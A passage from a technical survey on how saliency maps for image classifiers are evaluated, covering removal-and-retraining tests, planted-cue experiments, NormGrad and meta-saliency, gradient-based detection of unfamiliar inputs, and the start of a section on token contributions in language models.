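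A deeper problem is that a map can get a better ROAR score while revealing nothing about the network. The same paper shows this with a two-pixel example. Suppose the label always equals the first pixel and the second pixel is random. An informative map marks whichever pixel it scores as important to the network, which is the second pixel in half of all cases. Another map always marks the first pixel, regardless of the network. This map gets the better ROAR score because removing the first pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

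ROAR therefore measures how useful the removed pixels are to a new network for predicting the label, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them. Zhou and colleagues similarly object that if the original network used one feature and the retrained network reaches the same accuracy with another, a map that correctly marked the first feature will score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining means evaluating a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is removed.

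### Masks that give away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the greyed-out area can itself reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good map correctly marks the object for removal. A new network trained on the altered images can then answer correctly from the position of the grey area, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

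In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that real masks leak a great deal of information about the class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values, and it named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect and doesn't require retraining the model. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise.

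The fill-in changed the ranking of methods. The table compares four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, all with retraining. VarGrad measures how much the maps of noisy copies vary.

| Pixels removed first | Fill-in | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | One colour | Plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad |
| Lowest-ranked | One colour | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
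| Highest-ranked | Noisy average | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Lowest-ranked | Noisy average | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

When removed pixels were filled with a single colour, SmoothGrad ranked as either the worst or the best version, depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders was −0.01. Filling with the noisy average instead raised it to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

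These results also conflict with Hooker and colleagues' finding that the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad did far better than the original. The datasets and the fill-in both differ, so the comparison does not show which caused the conflict. Agreement between two removal orders is weaker evidence than it seems, because both could share a bias. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, and blurring still improved the score in 76 to 78 of 81 comparisons.

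Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, showed about 3,200 online workers partly hidden pictures of food and animals. They first revealed the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest, then added more until the worker could name the content. Grad-CAM did best, and none of four automated tests gave the same ranking as the workers' results. However, the researchers' version of ROAR masked only the training pictures, which brings back the mismatch between training and test pictures that Hooker and colleagues had removed. Even if a person can recognise a dog from a few patches, the network may not have used those patches.

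### Fill-in and choice of class in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues used deletion and insertion on their breast MRI classifier to test how much such choices affect the result. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches and combines them using a calculation called attention. It therefore allows attention masking, an option convolutional networks lack, which drops a patch from the calculation without painting anything over it.

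The table gives the average confidence during deletion, where lower is better. HiResCAM uses the same formula as linear approximation. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention values.

| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
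| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random ranking and no method beat random by more than 0.01, but all three methods clearly beat random with attention masking. The "black" value lay far outside the range of values in the scans, and a network that ignored the scan would average about 0.33 with three classes, so the first black patches probably disrupted the network's predictions regardless of what they covered.

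Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods more clearly. However, the ranking could still be wrong, and a scan with missing patches may still be unfamiliar to the network.

Some attention-based maps are the same for every class, so comparing them with Grad-CAM's map for one class is unfair. The researchers therefore averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes and repeated the test with attention masking.

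| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |

Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM when the maps explained one class, but the order reversed when the maps were averaged. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that class information accounts for part of the advantage of class-specific maps. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of keeping only positive values, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change.

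The length of the test also made a difference. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of steps, at 0.110 compared with 0.117 for Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues note that patch size and whether one tracks the predicted or the true class can also affect such tests, but they did not vary either.

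### Photographs with a planted mark

Researchers can avoid masking if they know in advance what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues arranged this with photographs of similar bird species:

1. They gave every photograph a new label at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict it.
2. They altered the photographs with one of the two labels in a fixed region, by adding a watermark or a stripe of noise, shifting the colours of a stripe, blurring the edges, or darkening the centre.
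3. They trained a ResNet-34 on the result and kept it only if its accuracy on new pictures was above 95%.

Without the watermark, a network would be right about half the time, so an accurate network must be using the watermarked region. Zhou and colleagues argue that almost all of a map's absolute value should fall inside this region for pictures of both classes. This includes pictures without a watermark, because the network can use its absence as evidence for the other class.

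About 70 of 100 networks passed the accuracy threshold. Zhou and colleagues tested five methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP that is closely related to Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its map inside regions that covered 40% of the picture. None of the five methods consistently put nearly all of its map inside the region.

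Most maps also tracked learning poorly. A network must have relied more on the mark as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP with watermarks showed this increase clearly and consistently. Maps often highlighted a watermark that was present better than they highlighted where a missing watermark would be, so a map may mislead most about the class that the network recognises by a missing mark.

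The target of nearly 100% is somewhat too strict for maps of a class score. High accuracy requires only that the score fall on the right side of a threshold. The score may still vary with the bird's feathers, in which case an exact gradient would be nonzero outside the region, and weak values at every other pixel could add up to a large share of the total. A map that highlights none of the region still fails the test.

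### Blocks with and without a digit

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used both retraining and planted evidence in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They first trained some new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and others on only the pixels with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept.

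To find out why, they built pictures from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other always contained the same square pattern. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, yet their gradient maps marked both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the maps marked only the digit.

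Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map of one picture marks places where the evidence lies in other pictures. In a simplified version of the problem, each input has ten numbers, all zero except for a +1 or −1 at a random one of the first five positions, and the label is the sign of that number. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions, wherever the nonzero number is. Shah and colleagues proved that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same property, even though it could represent a function whose gradient highlights the nonzero position.

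Linear approximation and NormGrad applied to the inputs would both succeed in this example, because multiplying by the input removes the four positions that contain zero. But the empty block in the pictures contains a pattern, so multiplying by the input would not remove it.

Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is meant to show. Shah and colleagues blacked out the square pattern and almost no predictions changed, so the networks did not need it. But a blacked-out block still contains no digit, whereas the gradient measures what would happen if strokes began to appear there. A network that looks for digits in both places should respond to those strokes. By Zhou and colleagues' reasoning about absent watermarks, the empty block might deserve some credit. Still, a reader who takes the map to show where the digit is would be misled.

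Networks trained adversarially, to resist small changes to the image, had gradient maps that marked only the digit. The maps of such networks can therefore be more accurate as well as cleaner, but they do not explain a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset whose images stay familiar to a model after evidence is removed. It contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are computer models, the software can draw one without its beak and leave no grey hole. The training set includes birds with missing parts, and every species that fits the remaining parts counts as correct.

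Hesse and colleagues test a map by adding up its values within each part and comparing each total with how much the class score falls when that part is missing. If removing the tail lowers the score most, the tail should have the highest total. Other tests keep only the parts that a map marks as important, or remove them, and check whether the prediction changes. The team used these tests to evaluate 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

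The measured importance of a part still depends on how the network handles redundancy. The 50 species come from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so four parts usually identify a bird without the fifth. If the beak is missing, the other four parts fit another species in only about 6% of cases. A network could therefore use the beak heavily and still hardly change its answer when the beak is removed.

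Hesse and colleagues partly allow for this. In one test, a map only has to mark a set of parts sufficient to identify the species. But when they compare single parts, they assume a simplified model that treats each part separately, and they acknowledge that real networks don't necessarily work that way.

In another test with a known answer, Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter more to the first network. Li and colleagues compared saliency methods using this test, insertion, the Pointing Game, and checks of sensitivity and stability. No method was best on every measure, but Grad-CAM was among those that did fairly well on most.

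### Do planted cues resemble natural ones?

Removal tests can be run on the ordinary networks and pictures that people want to explain, but their scores depend on the shape of the removed area and what replaces it. Planting evidence gives researchers a known answer to check a map against, but only for networks trained on altered data. None of these studies reports a result for NormGrad, so they offer no direct evidence about its faithfulness.

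Some natural cues resemble planted ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Its patients have cancer more often than those of a general hospital, so a network could learn to predict cancer from the stamp. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow used a similar shortcut.

In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, the mark was the only useful evidence, whereas ordinary networks can combine many overlapping, partly reliable cues. In a further experiment, they made the original species partly or fully predictive again, so the mark's share of the map could justifiably fall. SHAP showed a clear fall for watermarks, but no method showed one for the other marks.

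FunnyBirds comes closer to natural pictures in one respect, because several parts can identify the same bird. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured body parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. Making the pictures more realistic therefore does not necessarily make the networks use more realistic cues.

People searching for an unknown shortcut also have a harder task than people testing for a known one, since they don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted artefacts and examined whether explanations would reveal this to someone unaware of the artefact. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred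 background. Saliency maps could also suggest that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency map before using it to look for shortcuts. The test is to train a network that must rely on a known cue and check whether the map highlights that cue. If the map misses a cue that predicts the label perfectly, there is little reason to trust it to highlight a weaker one. Success is less informative, because a map that highlights a watermark may still miss a colour shift.

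## Maps computed through a training step, and tests that take the step

The tests so far measure how well a map reflects what a network relies on to classify a picture. Taking a training step and measuring the result can show whether a map of contributions to the weight gradient describes what the network would learn from the picture.

### Removing a term and changing a pixel

A location's contribution is one term in the sum that makes up a weight gradient. Removing that term leaves the others unchanged, but altering the pixels at that location can change every term, because each g_u depends on the entire picture through the later layers and the loss.

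In the three-pixel toy classifier, pixels A, B and C have values of 0.1, 3 and 5 and weights of 2, −0.5 and 0. Each pixel's term is the prediction error, −0.79, times its value. Setting pixel B to zero removes its own term, but it also raises the probability of the correct class from 21% to 55%. This shrinks the prediction error to −0.45 and changes pixel C's term from −3.93 to −2.25, although pixel C's value has not changed.

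| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pixel's own term | 0.08 | 2.36 | 3.93 |
| Change in the whole gradient when the pixel becomes zero | 0.20 | 2.89 | 3.93 |
| Rate of change of the whole gradient for a tiny change in the pixel | 2.10 | 1.12 | 0.79 |

For tiny changes, the order of the pixels reverses. Pixel A has a large weight, so brightening it a little changes the prediction error, which multiplies every term. Pixel C doesn't affect the score, so brightening it changes only its own term. NormGrad measures the size of a location's own term, so it would rank pixel C first, and its ranking doesn't show how the gradient would change if the picture changed.

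### Leaving terms out of real training steps

The size of a term does have a practical use, which researchers found while trying to make training cheaper. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Efficient Backpropagation with Variance-Controlled Adaptive Sampling*, save computation by leaving out some of the terms in each weight gradient. They keep term i with probability q_i and divide it by q_i when they keep it, so the result is correct on average. The added variance is

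Σ_i ((1 − q_i) / q_i) × ‖g_i‖² × ‖x_i‖²

For a fixed number of terms, this is smallest when q_i is proportional to ‖g_i‖ × ‖x_i‖, which is NormGrad's score. The formula has no cross terms because the software keeps or drops each term independently, so the errors at different locations cancel on average.

The three-location example had contributions with norms of 5, 25 and 5. If one keeps 1.4 terms on average, the best probabilities for keeping them are 0.2, 1 and 0.2, and the added variance is 200. Keeping each term with the same probability would add a variance of 771.

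The method preserved the course of the training loss and the final accuracy on all the language and vision tasks tested. It cut computation by up to 74% for the backward pass and up to 50% for training as a whole. Some of the models were vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches, so the terms were close equivalents of NormGrad's locations. However, the method also skips whole training examples and adjusts the sampling rates during training, so the savings do not come from the product of norms alone.

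*Faster Neural Network Training with Approximate Tensor Operations* (Adelman and Silberstein, 2018) had already applied the same sampling rule, which comes from earlier work on matrix multiplication. It also tested keeping the largest terms without rescaling them. A small digit classifier lost no accuracy when 40% of the terms were kept. But the terms corresponded to input features, or to channels in convolutional networks, so the result provides little evidence about locations.

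Always keeping the largest terms can also do harm. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Mask*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and set the gradient to zero at half the locations in most of its blocks, choosing the locations separately for each of 16 groups of channels.

| Locations kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 78.2% |
| Half, with the largest gradients | 75.86% |
| Half, where the gradient's size contrasts most with its surroundings | 80.26% |

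The locations with the largest gradients were therefore not the best ones to learn from. This is only indirect evidence about NormGrad, because the ranking ignored the activations. The mask also stopped the gradient from reaching earlier layers, whereas removing a term from one layer's weight gradient would not affect those layers. The comparison has no row for randomly chosen locations, so we can't tell whether the problem was choosing large gradients or losing half the gradient.

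The choice between random sampling and a fixed rule may also matter. Random sampling can include small terms, and it compensates for the terms it drops. A fixed rule discards small terms at every step, so a pattern that produces only small terms never affects the weights.

### Meta-saliency

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a way to bring a training step into any gradient-based map, which they call meta-saliency. Instead of the current loss, they use the loss that the network would have after a small step on the same picture and target class. Write ℓ(θ) for the loss with weights θ, and G for its gradient with respect to the weights. After a step with learning rate ε, the loss is

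ℓ(θ − εG)

For a small ε, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(θ − εG) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ε‖G‖²

The map needs the gradient of this expression with respect to θ. The derivative of ‖G‖² is 2HG, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, so the gradient is

G − 2εHG

H is far too large to compute for a real network, since it has one entry for every pair of weights. But HG is only the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along G. One can estimate it by taking a step of size h and comparing the gradients before and after:

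HG ≈ (G − ∇ℓ(θ − hG)) / h

Rebuffi and colleagues step backward along the gradient and choose h = 2ε. The factor of 2ε then cancels the division by h, the two copies of G cancel as well, and what remains is

∇ℓ(θ − 2εG)

This is the weight gradient computed after an ordinary training step with learning rate 2ε. The software runs one forward and backward pass to get G, temporarily updates the weights, and runs a second pass to compute the map, so meta-saliency needs one extra forward and backward pass. As ε approaches zero, the map approaches the usual one.

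A loss with a single weight shows why the step doubles. Suppose ℓ = θ²/2 and ε = 0.1. The loss after the inner step is 0.81 × θ²/2, so its derivative at θ = 1 is 0.81. The original derivative is 0.9 after a step of 0.1 and 0.8 after a step of 0.2, which is much closer to 0.81.

In the toy classifier, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from 2, −0.5 and 0 to about 2.01, −0.26 and 0.39. Linear approximation on the class score gives the pixels 0.2, −1.5 and 0 before the step and 0.2, −0.8 and 2.0 after it. Pixel C goes from last to first by magnitude because its weight is no longer zero. The contributions to the real weights' gradient all shrink by the same factor, because each is still the prediction error times the pixel value, so a map of them would look the same after rescaling. In a deeper network, the step can change the gradient by different amounts at different locations,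 which can change the pattern too.

Meta-saliency is more directly connected to training than the virtual identity layer, because the training step changes the network's real weights. But the resulting map describes a slightly different network, so someone who wants to know why a deployed classifier made a decision has a reason to prefer the map from before the step.

### The costlier version from 2019

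Rebuffi and colleagues had introduced the idea a year earlier because NormGrad gives the same map whether one trains the network to do better or worse on a picture. Adding an inner step makes the two maps differ.

The 2019 version uses the full derivative of the loss after the step. With θ′ = θ − εG, this is

∇ℓ(θ′) − εH∇ℓ(θ′)

Rebuffi and colleagues estimated the second term from the gradients at two further sets of weights, one on either side of θ. With the passes at θ and θ′, this takes four forward and backward passes, compared with two for the 2020 version. In the one-weight example, it would give exactly 0.81. To keep the formula simple, they also treated the activations as the same for all these sets of weights, which they had observed to be roughly true.

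In the picture where NormGrad had highlighted both a cat and a dog for "tiger cat", the version with the inner step highlighted the cat. Reversing the step, so that it raised the loss, made the map highlight the dog. For pictures without a strong competing class, the maps with and without the inner step were similar, and they concluded that the version without it, which needs less computation, was enough.

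### Effect on class sensitivity

In 2020, Rebuffi and colleagues again compared the maps for the most and least likely classes, now with meta-saliency. The correlation between the two maps moved closer to zero for nearly all methods. In their example, a picture of a corgi, the linear approximation and selective NormGrad maps for the class "spider" looked more random after the inner step. They had predicted this, because a step towards a class that is not in the picture should destroy any information the map contained.

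But with the inner step, the two maps no longer describe the same network. One describes a network that has just trained on "corgi" and the other a network that has just trained on "spider", so some of the difference between the maps may come from the weights.

The two steps can also differ greatly in size. If the network gives "corgi" a probability of 99%, the prediction error for that class is only 0.01, while for "spider" it is close to 1. The same learning rate could then move the weights about a hundred times as far for the spider, which may be why the spider map became so disordered. As a control, a step of the same length in a random direction would show how much of the lower correlation comes simply from disturbing the network.

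In the weight randomisation test, the meta-saliency maps also kept their original appearance for longer as the researchers randomised the network from the output downwards. They attribute this to the step towards the target class. But a map is supposed to change when the trained weights are lost, and a training step on the picture partly retrains the random layers. The delay could therefore reflect what the network learns during the test.

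Rebuffi and colleagues also compared maps with and without the inner step at different points during training. They expected the step to matter less for pictures the network had trained on than for new ones. For both NormGrad and selective NormGrad, the two maps were less correlated on validation pictures than on training pictures. This is consistent with the loss gradient usually being smaller for pictures the network has already learned. The experiment shows that the step changes the map more when there is more to learn, but it doesn't show that the network learns from the highlighted locations.

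### Finding the filters behind an error

One can differentiate the weight gradient with respect to the pixels instead of evaluating it after a step. The resulting map shows how a small change to any pixel would alter the gradient, including through its effects on other locations.

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used this to study mistakes. They began by finding the filters that a mistake involves:

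1. They computed the gradient of the loss for the correct label and took the absolute value for each weight.
2. They averaged these values within each filter.
3. They subtracted the filter's average over the validation pictures and divided by its standard deviation.

The last step matters because filters in early layers have larger gradients for almost every picture. After this correction, a high score means that the filter's gradient is unusually large for this picture.

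To check the scores, they switched off filters in a ResNet-50 for every ImageNet validation picture that it had misclassified. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered the confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%. Switching off random filters lowered it by about 7%, and switching off the lowest-scoring ones had no effect. Switching off about 30 of the highest-scoring filters corrected 12% of the pictures. The benefit declined when more were switched off, since some of these filters are also needed to recognise the right class.

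For each of more than 10,000 misclassified pictures, Levin and colleagues then took one real training step on that picture alone, updating only a limited number of filters. Updating the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the classification as often as updating the whole network.

This is partly to be expected. For a short step of fixed length, the loss falls in proportion to the length of the gradient over the updated filters, so updating filters with unusually large gradients should lower it more. The effect on other pictures is better evidence. For each picture, the team searched a separate test set for the ten misclassified pictures with the most similar filter scores. Updating the high-scoring filters improved the results on these ten more than updating random or low-scoring filters did, although the step had not used those pictures.

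To find the responsible parts of a picture, they chose a few high-scoring filters, copied the list of scores, and multiplied those filters' scores by 100 in the copy. They then differentiated the cosine distance between the two lists with respect to the pixels. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel would strongly affect how much the chosen filters stand out.

In one example, the ResNet-50 mistook a great white shark for a killer whale. The map for the ten highest-scoring filters marked a seal and a boat. Covering only the seal lowered the probability of "killer whale" but did not change the prediction, while covering all the most strongly marked areas corrected it. The ten filters' scores fell by up to 80% as more of the marked area was covered. Pasting that area into 40 other pictures of great white sharks raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, by an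 average of 3.75%.

A larger test used a network trained on half of ImageNet and the images it misclassified in the other half. Covering the highest-ranked pixels outside the object's box raised the average probability of the correct class and lowered that of the wrong one. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect on either. The comparison did not include an ordinary saliency map for the wrong class, which might have marked the same areas.

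These masking tests show that the marked pixels affect the network's current mistake. The team did not train on the masked pictures, so the tests don't show what the network would learn from those pixels.

### Which part of a training picture helps with a test picture?

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, did train on masked pictures. Their method links a prediction on one picture to regions of another picture, from the training data. They start from the cosine between the weight gradients of the two pictures' losses:

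S = cos(∇ℓ(training picture), ∇ℓ(test picture))

If the cosine is positive, a small step on the training picture lowers the loss on the test picture. To get a map, they differentiate S with respect to the training picture's pixels and average the result over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. Bacha and George trace such pixel-level calculations to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, who used them to design harmful training data. Related methods had already scored the influence of individual words in text.

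The map of a training picture depends on the test picture. When a training picture contained both a person and a dog, the map marked the person for a test picture labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog". When the network had mistaken a sheep for a dog, one of the most harmful training pictures contained both animals, and the map marked the dog.

To test the maps, Bacha and George trained a small convolutional network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and set the rest aside. They then:

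1. picked 50 random test pictures and, for each, the 20 set-aside pictures whose gradients were most helpful, for 1,000 pairs in total;
2. kept the top-ranked pixels of each set-aside picture and replaced the others with the dataset's average;
3. took one plain gradient step on the masked picture and measured the change in the loss on the test picture;
4. repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

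A negative change means that the step helped.

| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, top-ranked | Change in test loss, random | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
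| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

With 20% of the pixels kept, the training step on the top-ranked pixels beat the one on random pixels by 0.161. The gap was no longer significant at 70%, where the two sets largely overlap.

This is the most direct evidence that a map can identify parts of a picture that matter for learning, because the experiment measures the effect of an actual step, but it has several limitations. Complete pictures helped more than any masked version, yet keeping the top 10% of pixels helped more than keeping the top 20% to 70%, so the benefit did not grow steadily as more useful pixels were kept. Steps on a random 20% to 40% of pixels made the test loss worse, which suggests that part of the gap between the map's top pixels and random ones comes from the harm done by training on scattered dots.

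The shape of the mask could also contribute, as it does in ROAR. Averaging over noisy copies tends to produce maps with connected regions, and a network may learn more from a connected patch of an animal than from the same number of isolated pixels. A control could keep the pixels ranked highest for an unrelated test picture, which would form similar shapes. The intervals may also be too narrow, because each group of 20 pairs shares a test picture and the pairs within it are therefore not independent.

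### The red patch

Bacha and George also used their method to uncover a planted shortcut. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often mistook sheep for cows in test pictures, which had no square.

On one such test picture, Grad-CAM mostly marked the sheep. The red square that caused the mistake was missing from the picture, so a map of that picture could at best highlight the place where the square would have been, as with the missing watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. By gradient cosine, the most influential training pictures were of sheep with the square, and the pixel map marked the square in them.

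Grad-CAM had the harder task in this comparison, however, because Bacha and George applied it only to the test picture. Grad-CAM might well have marked the red square in a training picture. Their method adds a way to choose which training pictures to look at.

In another experiment, on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, they varied the share of dog pictures that had a coloured patch, using 17 values from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with a patch for dogs, and more of the highest-ranked pixels in the harmful training pictures fell inside the patch. The maps therefore tracked how strongly the network relied on the shortcut, which most ordinary maps had failed to do in Zhou and colleagues' tests. But each setting used only five test pictures.

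### Does a large gradient mean that there is a lot to learn?

Researchers have disagreed about whether a large weight gradient means that the network still has a lot to learn from a picture, though that seems the natural way to read it. The disagreement arose in work on detecting pictures unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat given to a network that reads digits.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) calls one side of the dispute the feature-extraction hypothesis. On this view, most of a deep network extracts features that should already work well for familiar pictures, so if learning a picture would require a large change to the network, the picture must be new. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) similarly argues that unfamiliar pictures should have larger gradients, because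 the network lacks the features to represent them.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found the opposite. In their method, GradNorm (not to be confused with NormGrad), familiar pictures have larger gradients. GradNorm's loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from giving every class an equal chance, and they are usually further from equal for familiar pictures because the network is more confident about them.

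For the weights of the last layer, the sum of the absolute gradients is

(sum of the absolute activations) × Σ_k |p_k − t_k|

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and t_k is the target. This is the same separation into activations and gradients that gives NormGrad its formula, with absolute values in place of squares. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar picture produce activations of the same size. The second factor is then as follows.

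| Picture | Predicted probabilities | Target: the predicted class | Target: all classes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.04 | 1.29 |
| Unfamiliar | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.20 | 0.13 |

Either picture can have the larger gradient, depending on the target. Huang and colleagues measured the same reversal, although the two groups of pictures overlapped much more when the target was the predicted class. This makes sense because familiar pictures also had stronger activations, which increase their gradients and partly offset their smaller prediction errors.

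On ImageNet, GradNorm wrongly accepted 55% of unfamiliar pictures when it correctly accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. It worked best with the gradients of the last layer alone. Using the whole network's gradients raised the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted to 69%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gradient reveals missing features, since the features come from the earlier layers.

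Igoe and colleagues took this objection further. Both factors in the last-layer formula come from the forward pass, so they can be computed without gradients. They compared detectors by the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. In six tests with small pictures, the factor based on probabilities alone averaged 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. On ImageNet, the size of the activations multiplied by a different measure of the class scores reached 87.9%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm.

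They also designed a gradient score meant to require real learning. A network can easily fit a single picture, because it only has to output the right probabilities at one point. They therefore added one training example from each class to the loss, so that the network would have to fit the new picture without forgetting the familiar ones. The last layer scored 92.5% and the whole network 78.7%, but the whole network should have scored higher if new features were the reason for the large gradients.

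The result counts against the hypothesis as an explanation of these detectors, but unfamiliar pictures may still require new features. A norm over a whole network can hide what happens in individual layers. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found that in generative models, a few layers with very large gradients dominated the total and the norms of different layers were not strongly correlated.

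Later work still uses the idea. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) says that gradients are generally smaller for familiar pictures, but that the differences have not yet been studied comprehensively. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that gradients are larger and more erratic for unfamiliar pictures.

The same caution applies to NormGrad. A large score at a location doesn't show that the network lacks a feature it needs there. The score can be large because the activations there are strong, because the chosen target differs greatly from the prediction, or because the output is sensitive to that location.

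### The experiment missing from the NormGrad papers

Rebuffi and colleagues subtitled their 2019 paper *Finding the Pixels that Matter for Training*, but supported this claim only with example maps. Their 2020 paper cites Hooker and colleagues' test of removing pixels and retraining, but does not use it. Neither paper tests NormGrad by masking the locations it ranks highest, training on what remains, and measuring how much less the network learns.

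A simple version would need only one training step:

1. Take a picture that the network has not trained on and compute each location's contribution to the weight gradient of a real convolutional layer.
2. Remove the contributions of the 10% of locations that NormGrad ranks highest, without changing the picture.
3. Update the layer with the remaining gradient and measure the loss on this picture and on other pictures of the same class.
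4. Repeat this with random locations, and with rankings based on the activation norm alone and the gradient norm alone.

The three-location example shows why the outcome is uncertain. A small step along the full gradient raises the class score by 625 per unit of step size. Without location 1's contribution, the rise is 565, and without location 2's, the score does not rise. Removing location 3's contribution improves the step, increasing the rise to 685, yet NormGrad gives locations 1 and 3 the same score. For very small steps on the same picture, the dot product of a location's contribution with the full gradient predicts these effects exactly, so any advantage of NormGrad would have to appear on other pictures or over longer training.

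One could also mask the pixels themselves and train a network on the masked pictures. This would be closer to the subtitle's claim, but it would bring back the problems of ROAR, such as masks that reveal the class and an advantage for blurry maps. Removing contributions avoids these problems because the network still receives the complete picture.

If removing the top-ranked contributions slowed learning more than removing equally large random patches, that would support the claim that NormGrad finds locations that matter for training. If ranking by the activation norm worked just as well, the gradient would add little, and one forward pass would be enough to make the map.

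## Token contributions in language models

In a language model, token positions take the place of image locations. The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two weight matrices with an activation function between them, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at each position, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to predict the next token.

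The model applies the same matrices at every position, so the gradient of each matrix is a sum of outer products g_u x_uᵀ over the tokens u, as for a 1×1 convolution.

An outer product has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of one row, and a sum of n outer products has rank at most n. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make gradients easier to study. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has about 4.2 million weights, but for the six-token prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", six pairs of vectors, with about 31,000 numbers in total, are enough to rebuild its gradient exactly.

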